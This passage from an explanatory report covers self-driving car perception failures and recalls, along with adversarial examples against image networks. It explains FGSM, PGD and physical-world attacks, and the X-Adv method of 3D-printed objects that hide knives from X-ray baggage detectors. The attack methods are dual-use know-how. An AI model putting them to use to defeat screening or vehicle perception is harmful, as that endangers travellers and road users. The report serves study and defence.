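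The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

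Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassifies it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim, made after its engineers had studied the crash in detail.

### Why braking for nothing is dangerous

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for an object that isn't there, with another car following one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. A car that stops completely on a motorway is also an obstacle for everyone approaching from behind.

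The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say why the test cars had slowed or stopped, so it is unclear how many of these collisions involved phantom braking.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the published reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software had reacted to something that wasn't there, to something real, or to a fault elsewhere in the car.

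Developers therefore cannot make a car safe just by having it brake at the slightest suspicion. They face the same trade-off as the people who set the threshold on a cargo scanner, except that a false alarm on the road can injure someone.

### Recent investigations and recalls

The clearest recent case of a perception fault concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies only on cameras. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is looking at six more incidents.

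Tesla has software that should detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the problem, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

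Obscured views remain a problem even with other sensors. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

A Waymo recall from June 2026 involved failures of both perception and planning. Its cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed "to recognize the construction zone", according to the defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended motorway driving the next day.

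In two other Waymo recalls, the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a more accurate detector would not have fixed either fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

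A crash on 8 May 2026 is harder to classify. A police officer directing traffic waved a Waymo car to a stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. This account of Waymo's recall filing comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, though Reuters also reports that the officer was temporarily out of view. The car had interpreted the signal correctly, but it apparently stopped acting on it once the officer was hidden. In Tempe, Uber's software similarly lost useful information about the past when it needed it.

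These documents attribute the crashes and recalls to ordinary conditions, such as low sun and roadworks, and to software that handled them badly. None of them lists an attack as a cause.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes, so a badly placed sign might confuse one driver in a hundred while the rest pass it safely. Cars that run the same software share its weaknesses, so a sign that confuses one may confuse many. They won't all fail every time, because distance, light and viewing angle vary, but their errors can cluster in one place. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on a single day are an example.

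The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with an estimated defect rate of 100 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). This rate means that every car had the flaw, but it doesn't mean that every car would drive into a flood. A single incident involving an empty car prompted the recall.

Shared software also lets a company correct a fault quickly. Waymo had installed an interim update on all the affected cars by 20 April, the day of that incident. But a quick fix may not work. NHTSA has asked whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked, since most of the violations the agency is examining came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's cars also entered closed motorway lanes again in the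 autumn. In November, California barred them from its motorways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

If cars share a weakness, an object that makes one car misread the road might do the same to thousands of others. An altered sign stays by the road for every car that passes, while altering a shipment affects only that shipment.

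### When nobody is ready to take over

The Tempe operator had gone around the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she spent about a third of her last drive looking down. The NTSB calls this kind of inattention automation complacency, and long stretches without a problem make it more likely.

Even an attentive driver needs to know that something is wrong. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to step in. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before touching the brake, so an alert just before impact comes too late.

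A driverless car has nobody on board to step in, so it matters more that its sensors and software do not all fail for the same reason. Volvo's simulation suggests how much a separate braking system can help. It would help less if the same error affected both systems, as could happen if both relied on the same camera image.

### Who would attack a car?

A smuggler owns the cargo, decides how to pack it and can profit each time a network misses it. Crashing a stranger's car earns an attacker nothing in itself, so the likely motives are sabotage, extortion of a robotaxi company, insurance fraud or a wish to harm a particular person. The incendiary parcels of 2024 show that some attackers accept indiscriminate harm, but such attackers have simpler methods that require no knowledge of neural networks, such as removing a stop sign or dropping an object from a bridge.

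But a road is much easier to reach than a cargo scanner. Anyone can leave an object beside it, and an alteration that looks harmless to people could stay there unnoticed. It might also affect only automated cars, which would appeal to someone who wanted to damage one company. So the weaker financial motive is a reason to expect fewer attacks on cars than on cargo screening, but not to rule them out.

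There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone causing a crash in public traffic by deceiving a car's perception software. People have interfered with automated cars in cruder ways. The NTSB's list of Uber incidents includes two in which a passer-by vandalised a stopped test car, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. These were real obstructions, and the cars stayed put until someone removed the cones.

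The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to suspect one and find the altered object before someone took it away. Crash records may not help much. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

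## Why can a small change make a network miss an object?

A neural network computes a score by adding up small contributions from every number in the image. An attacker who knows how each number affects the score can shift each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each shift has little effect alone, but thousands of them together can push the score for a weapon or a pedestrian below the detector's threshold. *Hidden Messages Fool AI*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts an early demonstration in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google made a network label a yellow school bus an ostrich by changing the image in ways people could not see.

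Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The change can also be visible, like a sticker on a sign.

### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear score, in which the network multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results:

w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, he subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. The score then falls by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so each pixel's value changes by two or three steps.

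Suppose the score s for "knife" is 0.5 and the software converts scores to confidences with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives a confidence of 0.62. For a linear score w·x, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per input that exactly reverses the score as 2|w·x| / Σ|wᵢ|, which is 0.01 here. That change lowers the score to −0.5 and the confidence to 0.38, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 no longer reports the knife.

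The number of inputs matters because the attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction, while ordinary variation partly cancels out. If the pixels in this example varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would vary by about 0.25 from one image to the next, and the attacker could change it by four times as much. Neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent, so the ratio will differ, but the attacker's advantage tends to grow with the number of pixels.

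In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes a small part of the image as much as he likes and leaves the rest alone. The same sum shows why this can work. Changing 100 of the 10,000 inputs, or 1 per cent of the image, by 1.0 each also moves the score by 1.

### Finding the right direction

A deep network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but it behaves much like one for small changes to any particular image, with the gradient in place of the weights. Training computes how the network's error would change if each of its weights changed slightly. An attacker can use the same calculation to find how the error depends on each pixel, then adjust the pixels to increase the error.

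Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by ε. The researchers tried this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. One type of network went from getting about 1 per cent of digits wrong to 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its mistakes.

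A single large step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give it in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. To make the network give a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead reduces the loss for that answer.

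Small changes made by PGD can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.1 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent when the attack could change each pixel by up to 3 of its 255 brightness steps, and to 0.7 per cent when the limit was 8 steps.

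### What changes with a detector

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, but a detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, so an attacker who wants to hide an object must make the detector reject every box that covers it. Suppose four boxes cover a lorry, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.77 and 0.60. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps only the first. If an attack lowers only that box's score below the detection threshold, the software keeps the 0.84 box instead and still detects the lorry.

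Attacks on detectors therefore combine the losses of many boxes. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes an early method that adds up these losses and, in each round, targets only the boxes that the network still labels correctly. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports that the detector's mAP fell further when the attack included more overlapping candidate boxes.

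*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers, because the attack must mislead the network in several boxes of different sizes. But neighbouring boxes use much the same feature maps, so a change that lowers one score often lowers others. An appearing attack is easier in one respect, since a single box above the threshold is enough to cause a false alarm.

### How an attack survives the physical world

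The attacks described so far edit the digital image. Someone who alters a road sign or packs a suitcase controls only the object, not the image that the camera or scanner produces. Blur, a change of angle or poor printing may remove fine patterns that work in a file. Sound recordings have the same problem. According to Communications of the ACM, Nicholas Carlini's speech recordings with hidden commands fooled a speech recogniser when he supplied them as files, but failed when he played them through a loudspeaker.

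Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered object x′ that maximises an average:

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each transformation t is one way the object might appear to the camera, with its own distance, angle, lighting and noise, and E is the average over all of them. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label y*. The second term penalises visible differences d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

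Averaging a stop sign's score over several distances can change which attack pattern ranks as most effective. For example, one pattern might cut the score from 0.90 to 0.05 at one distance but have no effect at four others, for an average of 0.73. A second pattern might cut the score to 0.40 at all five distances. The first produces the lowest single score, but only the second keeps the sign below a threshold of 0.50 as a car approaches.

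Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. They altered 1,000 photographs, and under random changes in rotation, scale, brightness and noise, the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4 per cent of views on average. For simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4 per cent. They then made two objects on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and labelled it correctly in 10. Two objects are a small sample, but they show that the attack can still work after printing and photography.

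Athalye and colleagues found that making the method work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which is easier for people to notice. In an X-ray scanner, the main variations would be the object's orientation and whatever lies above and below it. An attacker would also have to change the object's shape and material instead of its colour.

### Three explanations

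These methods find harmful changes but don't explain why trained networks have so many. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed excessive linearity. Developers favour networks that respond in nearly straight lines because they are easier to train, but in such networks the effects of small changes to many inputs add up. When the researchers moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines. When they attacked a purely linear model for telling 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

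Radial basis function (RBF) networks, by comparison, give confident answers only near patterns they have learned. An RBF network still got 55.4 per cent of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent. RBF networks do not generalise well, however, so they are not a practical replacement. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. The linear explanation covers how small changes add up, but does little to explain why training picks out patterns that people cannot see.

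Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns are real information. In their terms, a feature is any function f of the image, and with labels y of +1 or −1 it is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A visual feature is robust if it stays useful for classification after the worst permitted change to each image. A faint texture may predict "dog" very well across thousands of photographs, yet be easy to reverse with small changes. Training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses the texture along with the ears and tail.

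To test this, the researchers slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat". They kept that label, although a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

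In one version, they chose each wrong label at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned visible shapes from this second version would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. Crawford and colleagues later repeated both versions.

| Training images (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on normal photographs, 2019 | 2026 repeat |
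|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Guessing among ten classes | 10% | 10% |

In both studies the new networks did far better than guessing, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, with random labels, information about the visible shapes may have helped the networks slightly. The fixed-label version is stronger evidence because relying on the visible shapes would have led to the wrong answer.

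A third explanation comes from geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network must tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far a point can be, on average, from the nearest error. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

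A small change can make a network miss an object because most points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to any sizeable region, including a region of errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap that is centred on the pole and covers 1 per cent of a sphere. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a point on the equator is about 1.27 radii from the nearest error. In 10,000 dimensions, the distance is about 0.02 radii. If the errors covered the same area but were scattered, they would be even closer on average.

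This limit applies to classifiers that make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data. Real images also fill their space much less evenly than points on a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

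### What later work concluded

Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that hidden features might not cause every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues identified a second kind, which they call adversarial bugs. These exploit irregularities in one trained copy of a network and contain little that other copies recognise. When Crawford's team repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations chosen to work on only one copy, accuracy on normal photographs fell to 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, about the level of guessing.

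Other recent work looks at how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions for, so their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Stevinson and colleagues write the reading for feature j as

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where h is the network's internal state, aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, a vector of length 1. The sum is interference from other features. Normally few features are active at once and the interference stays small. But if 100 features each overlap with "gun" by 0.05, an attacker who lowers each of them by 0.1 lowers the reading for "gun" by 0.5.

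In small artificial networks, the changes PGD found closely matched those this theory predicted. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, though the weakness can have other causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this effect to the work of Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that such training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in.

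Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the origin of adversarial examples, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still calls it an open question. The accounts are largely compatible, because linearity explains how small changes add up and the feature account explains which patterns those changes imitate. The feature account has the most direct experimental support on real photographs. But most of this evidence comes from classifiers and small images, so how much each account explains may differ for cargo scans.

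### Why attacks transfer, and why they often fail to

An attacker rarely has the weights of the network in a customs scanner or a car. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020) explain that attackers usually design the attack on a substitute network instead and hope it also works on the real one. The paper reports that a single pattern designed on one well-known network could fool other networks on more than 53 per cent of images.

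If networks learn the same fragile features from similar data, an attack on those features should work on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on the relabelled images they had made with a sixth. The sixth network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images. In the artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike.

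An attack built on a substitute network can fail to transfer to the target because the target learned different features, or because the attack relies on a quirk of the substitute. Crawford and colleagues measured how much successful attacks on one network affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When each pixel could change by at most 3 brightness steps, about 40 per cent of the attacks had almost no effect on the other networks. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2 per cent had so little effect. Larger changes therefore transfer better, but people are more likely to notice them.

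Attacks that depend on one network's quirks also tend to fail when the image changes slightly. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images from attacks designed not to transfer, the original network returned to the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases. Such attacks would probably also fail if a camera captured the altered image.

Making an unknown network give one particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on the examples that had fooled a deep network, and it gave the same wrong label as the deep network for 54.6 per cent of them. Someone hiding a gun can accept any answer that misses it, but someone who wants a car to read a speed limit of 30 as 80 needs that specific error. An attack can therefore still succeed when a network's weights are secret, though it is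 less certain to.

### Fog, strange poses and deliberate attacks

Networks also fail when nobody is attacking them, for example when fog hides detail, a parked van covers half a pedestrian, or a gun lies end-on to the X-ray beam. In an adversarial failure, someone creates the difficult image deliberately. If a detector misses a gun in one orientation out of 1,000, random packing will hide about one gun in 1,000, but a smuggler who knows that orientation can use it every time.

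In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 30 detailed computer models of objects, including a school bus and a fire engine, in random positions and orientations, and showed the images to Inception-v3, a widely used classifier. For the median object, the classifier was right only 3.09 per cent of the time, which is the source of the often-quoted 97 per cent failure rate. On 36 ordinary views of each object, it was right 83.23 per cent of the time.

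The 97 per cent figure covers all the poses the researchers allowed, including vehicles upside down, far away or partly outside the picture. Gizmodo wrongly reported it as the failure rate for slight changes of position. Alcorn and colleagues measured small changes separately, starting from poses the classifier had recognised and changing one setting at a time. For a typical object, the smallest rotation that caused an error in 100 random trials was about 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Most rotations of that size may still have been harmless, since the figure records only the smallest one that failed.

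Other networks misread many of the same poses. ResNet-50, another classifier, misread 99.4 per cent of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, but it gave the same wrong label for only 27.7 per cent. In a comparison limited to 13 objects, the object detector YOLOv3 misread 75.5 per cent of the poses. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that one cause is the training photographs, because people usually photograph vehicles upright and from familiar angles.

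These 2018 results do not give an error rate for current detectors, but they are still a useful warning for baggage screening. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that objects in a scanned bag can lie in any orientation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places the study on the boundary between adversarial attacks and ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs. The poses can occur by accident, but an attacker can also search for them.

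More varied training data can help networks recognise objects in strange poses, but only to a limited extent. After Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on unusual poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On new objects from familiar classes, its error rate was still 89.2 per cent.

### Why good test results can mislead

High average accuracy does not guarantee good performance in rare conditions. If C is a condition such as fog, then

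P(error | C) ≤ P(error) / P(C)

If 1 per cent of test images show fog, a detector could fail on every one of them and still be 99 per cent accurate overall. Testers can find this problem by collecting enough foggy images and reporting the results on them separately.

Even that does not measure adversarial failure, because an attacker chooses inputs that ordinary data almost never contain. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss, E[J(θ, x, y)]. Against an attacker who may add a change δ of at most ε per pixel, the relevant quantity is

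E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all permitted δ

The network that Crawford and colleagues attacked did well on ordinary inputs but almost completely failed on inputs altered to cause errors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes performance on such altered inputs the goal of training, which is the basis of adversarial training.

Testers sometimes add random noise to images to check whether the detector still works. This measures how well it handles a noisy sensor, but reveals little about the worst case. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, an attacker can lower the score by 1. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by only 0.01. Hiding the knife took a shift of more than 0.5, which is over 50 times the typical random shift. The chance that random noise produces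 it is less than one in 10⁵⁴², so a tester could run a billion noise trials and never see the detector miss the knife.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on images with random noise did little to protect it from adversarial attack. A network trained without noise got 89.4 per cent of adversarial digits wrong. After training with two kinds of random noise, each with the same maximum size as the attack, the error rates were 86.2 and 90.4 per cent.

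## Which attacks on X-ray screening networks have been shown?

The main published attack on X-ray detectors is *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The attacker packs small 3D-printed objects near a knife in a bag so that the detector fails to identify the knife correctly. The paper describes this as the first physical adversarial attack on this kind of network. An earlier attack on a full-body X-ray scanner did not target a neural network.

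Liu and colleagues tested only baggage. There appears to be no published test of an adversarial attack on a network that reads cargo scans, so any conclusion about containers is inferred from results on baggage. Governments or scanner makers may have run such tests without publishing them.

### Why printed patterns disappear

An attacker can print a pattern and stick it on an object to attack a camera, but an X-ray beam passes through ink almost unchanged. If a layer of ink had μx = 0.001, where μ is the attenuation coefficient and x the thickness, it would transmit exp(−0.001), or 99.9 per cent, of the beam. That would change a pixel by about a quarter of one brightness step on the usual scale of 255. Painting an object doesn't change its colour in the scan, because the scan's colours represent materials. Someone attacking an X-ray network can therefore only vary the shape, thickness and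 material of real objects.

An attacker who adds a physical object has less freedom than one who edits the image file. An editor can brighten some pixels and darken others, but an added object absorbs X-rays, so it can only darken the scan.

Overlapping contents make the attack even harder. Suppose an added object lets half of the beam through. Over an empty part of the bag, it lowers the brightness from 1.00 to 0.50. Under a laptop that already blocks 95 per cent of the beam, the brightness drops only from 0.05 to 0.025, a change 20 times smaller. Placing the bag at a different angle also changes the object's outline and what it overlaps.

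### How X-Adv works

X-Adv uses the detector's gradients, like the attacks on photographs, but it also has to relate the detector's output to the shape of a solid object. Scanner makers keep their image processing secret, so the researchers approximated it with a formula fitted to scans of known materials. With this simulated scanner, software can calculate how slightly moving any point on the object's surface would change the detector's loss. It then moves the points to increase the loss, with a penalty for jagged shapes that would be hard to print.

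The location of the object has no such gradient. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different locations, receives a higher reward when the loss rises, and gradually comes to favour the locations that work. The whole problem is to find

max L( f( R(X, x_P,C) ), y ), over all permitted P and C

where X is the bag's contents, x_P,C is the added object with shape P at location C, R is the simulated scan, f is the detector, y stands for the correct labels and L is the classification loss. The researchers did not let the added objects cover the main part of the prohibited item. Hiding a knife behind a metal plate is ordinary concealment, and inspectors can easily spot the plate.

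### Results on digital images

The first tests added simulated objects to existing scans from OPIXray, a public collection of baggage images with five kinds of blade. Liu and colleagues attacked two general detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two designed for X-ray images, DOAM and LIM. All figures are mean average precision (mAP) on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | No attack | Plain added objects | X-Adv, designed on this detector | X-Adv, designed on another detector |
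|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 | 26.90 to 45.60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 | 28.37 to 30.01 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 | 38.59 to 55.12 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 | 39.31 to 53.67 |

Adding plain objects, without optimising their shape or location, lowered mAP by 6 to 12 points. X-Adv lowered it by 42 to 53 points, so most of the drop came from the attack's design rather than the extra clutter.

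The transfer attacks in the last column were weaker but still lowered mAP in every case. However, these four detectors are closely related, because they all extract features with the same type of network, VGG-16, and were trained on the same images. A vendor's secret network may have much less in common with the substitute an attacker trains.

The attack did less damage on HiXray, a collection of airport scans that includes batteries, liquids and electronics. DOAM's mAP fell from 63.43 to 38.96. Its average precision fell from 64.71 to 5.21 on one type of portable charger, but only from 97.14 to 95.49 on laptops. Liu and colleagues suggest that laptops fill so much of the image that the small added objects have little effect. DOAM's average precision on non-metallic lighters was 0.01 even without an attack.

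### Results from a real scanner

For the physical test, the researchers printed 16 objects, packed them with items such as laptops and headphones, and sent them through a commercial scanner of a kind used at stations and airports. This scanner was a different model from the one they had used to build the simulation. They collected 80 attacked scans and tested three detectors on them.

| Detector | No attack | Best placement | Slightly moved | Random placement |
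|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |

At the best placement, the attack worked almost as well with printed and scanned objects as with objects added digitally to the same 80 images. With the digital objects, mean average precision (mAP) was 30.28 for DOAM, 27.18 for Faster R-CNN and 29.56 for LIM.

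The attack depended heavily on placement. Small shifts and rotations restored 18 to 33 points of the detectors' mAP, and with random placement the attack lowered mAP by only 15 to 20 points. A passenger can choose where to put things in his bag, but the contents may move before the bag reaches the scanner.

Some of the remaining fall may not be due to the objects' design. The physical test did not include plain objects of similar size for comparison, and in the digital test plain objects alone caused a fall of up to 12 points. This matters most for random placement, where the total fall was not much more than 12 points.

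The averages also combine very different results for different blades. At the best placement, DOAM's average precision fell from 83.18 to 3.46 on utility knives, but only from 84.17 to 66.33 on scissors. These figures are imprecise because, with 80 scans and four classes, each probably depends on about 20 images.

An attacker may not need a new design for each item. In one physical test, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 45.52 with objects designed around other kinds of prohibited items and 33.16 with objects designed around the same kind.

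Liu and colleagues also published a larger set of physical scans, XAD, so that others could test their detectors. They scanned 210 arrangements of items without an attack and then with attacks at four levels of severity. DOAM's mAP was 91.74 without an attack, 72.98 at the mildest level and 27.50 at the most severe.

### Did the detectors miss the knives?

The main version of X-Adv counts any wrong label as a success, so the fall in mAP doesn't show how often the detector missed an item. If the detector labels a utility knife as scissors, its mAP falls, but an officer would still open the bag. The attack also produced many high-confidence false boxes, which lower mAP but draw attention to the bag.

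Liu and colleagues designed a second version that pushes every box towards the label "background", because a smuggler would want the detector to report nothing at all. They compared the two versions on digital OPIXray scans with DOAM, counting misses at a confidence threshold of 0.8.

| Aim of the attack | mAP | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.05 | 1,274 |
| No detection | 38.82 | 1,632 |

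The version that hid more objects had the higher mAP because it produced fewer false boxes, so ranking the attacks by mAP would misidentify the greater danger to a checkpoint. The counts of missed objects overstate the attacks' effect, since at such a strict threshold the detector would also miss some objects in unaltered scans.

The physical scans show that printed objects can badly disrupt a detector. But the researchers report no separate miss rate for these scans, so they don't show how often a bag with a knife would pass without any alarm.

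### Was it an attack on a commercial system?

The paper's introduction claims a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", but only the scanner was commercial. The researchers say they could not use the manufacturer's detection software because it was a trade secret, so they trained DOAM, LIM and Faster R-CNN on their own scans from that type of machine. The result shows that the attack can survive a real X-ray scan, but not that any product on sale would fail.

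Liu and colleagues treat these detectors as black boxes because they designed the objects on a separate copy of DOAM trained on other data. But one of the three targets was also DOAM. The test is harder than a white-box attack but probably easier than an attack on a vendor's unknown network.

They also acknowledge that human inspectors would still make it difficult to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint, but they did not test whether inspectors would notice the printed objects. Before publication, they shared their results and countermeasures with two providers of X-ray inspection services and an airport checkpoint that used such systems.

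### The countermeasures they tried

The simplest countermeasure was to train the detector on scans with random coloured patches that looked roughly like the added objects. On digital OPIXray scans, this raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.05 to 46.69 and hardly changed its score on clean scans. On physical scans, mAP under attack rose from 33.16 to 51.16.

Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images with correct labels, worked better when it used the same type of attack as the test. An SSD detector trained on X-Adv objects scored 53.47 on digital scans with different X-Adv objects, up from 19.20 for the ordinary SSD. Training on PGD's small pixel changes gave no such protection, and average precision on folding knives under attack was 20.19, compared with 24.11 for the ordinary detector.

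Adversarial training on X-Adv also gave the best result against the physical attack, a mean average precision (mAP) of 59.15. The same detector scored 32 points higher on clean scans, and its average precision on utility knives under attack was only 17.54. It is unclear whether the researchers redesigned the attack for each improved detector, as a determined attacker would.

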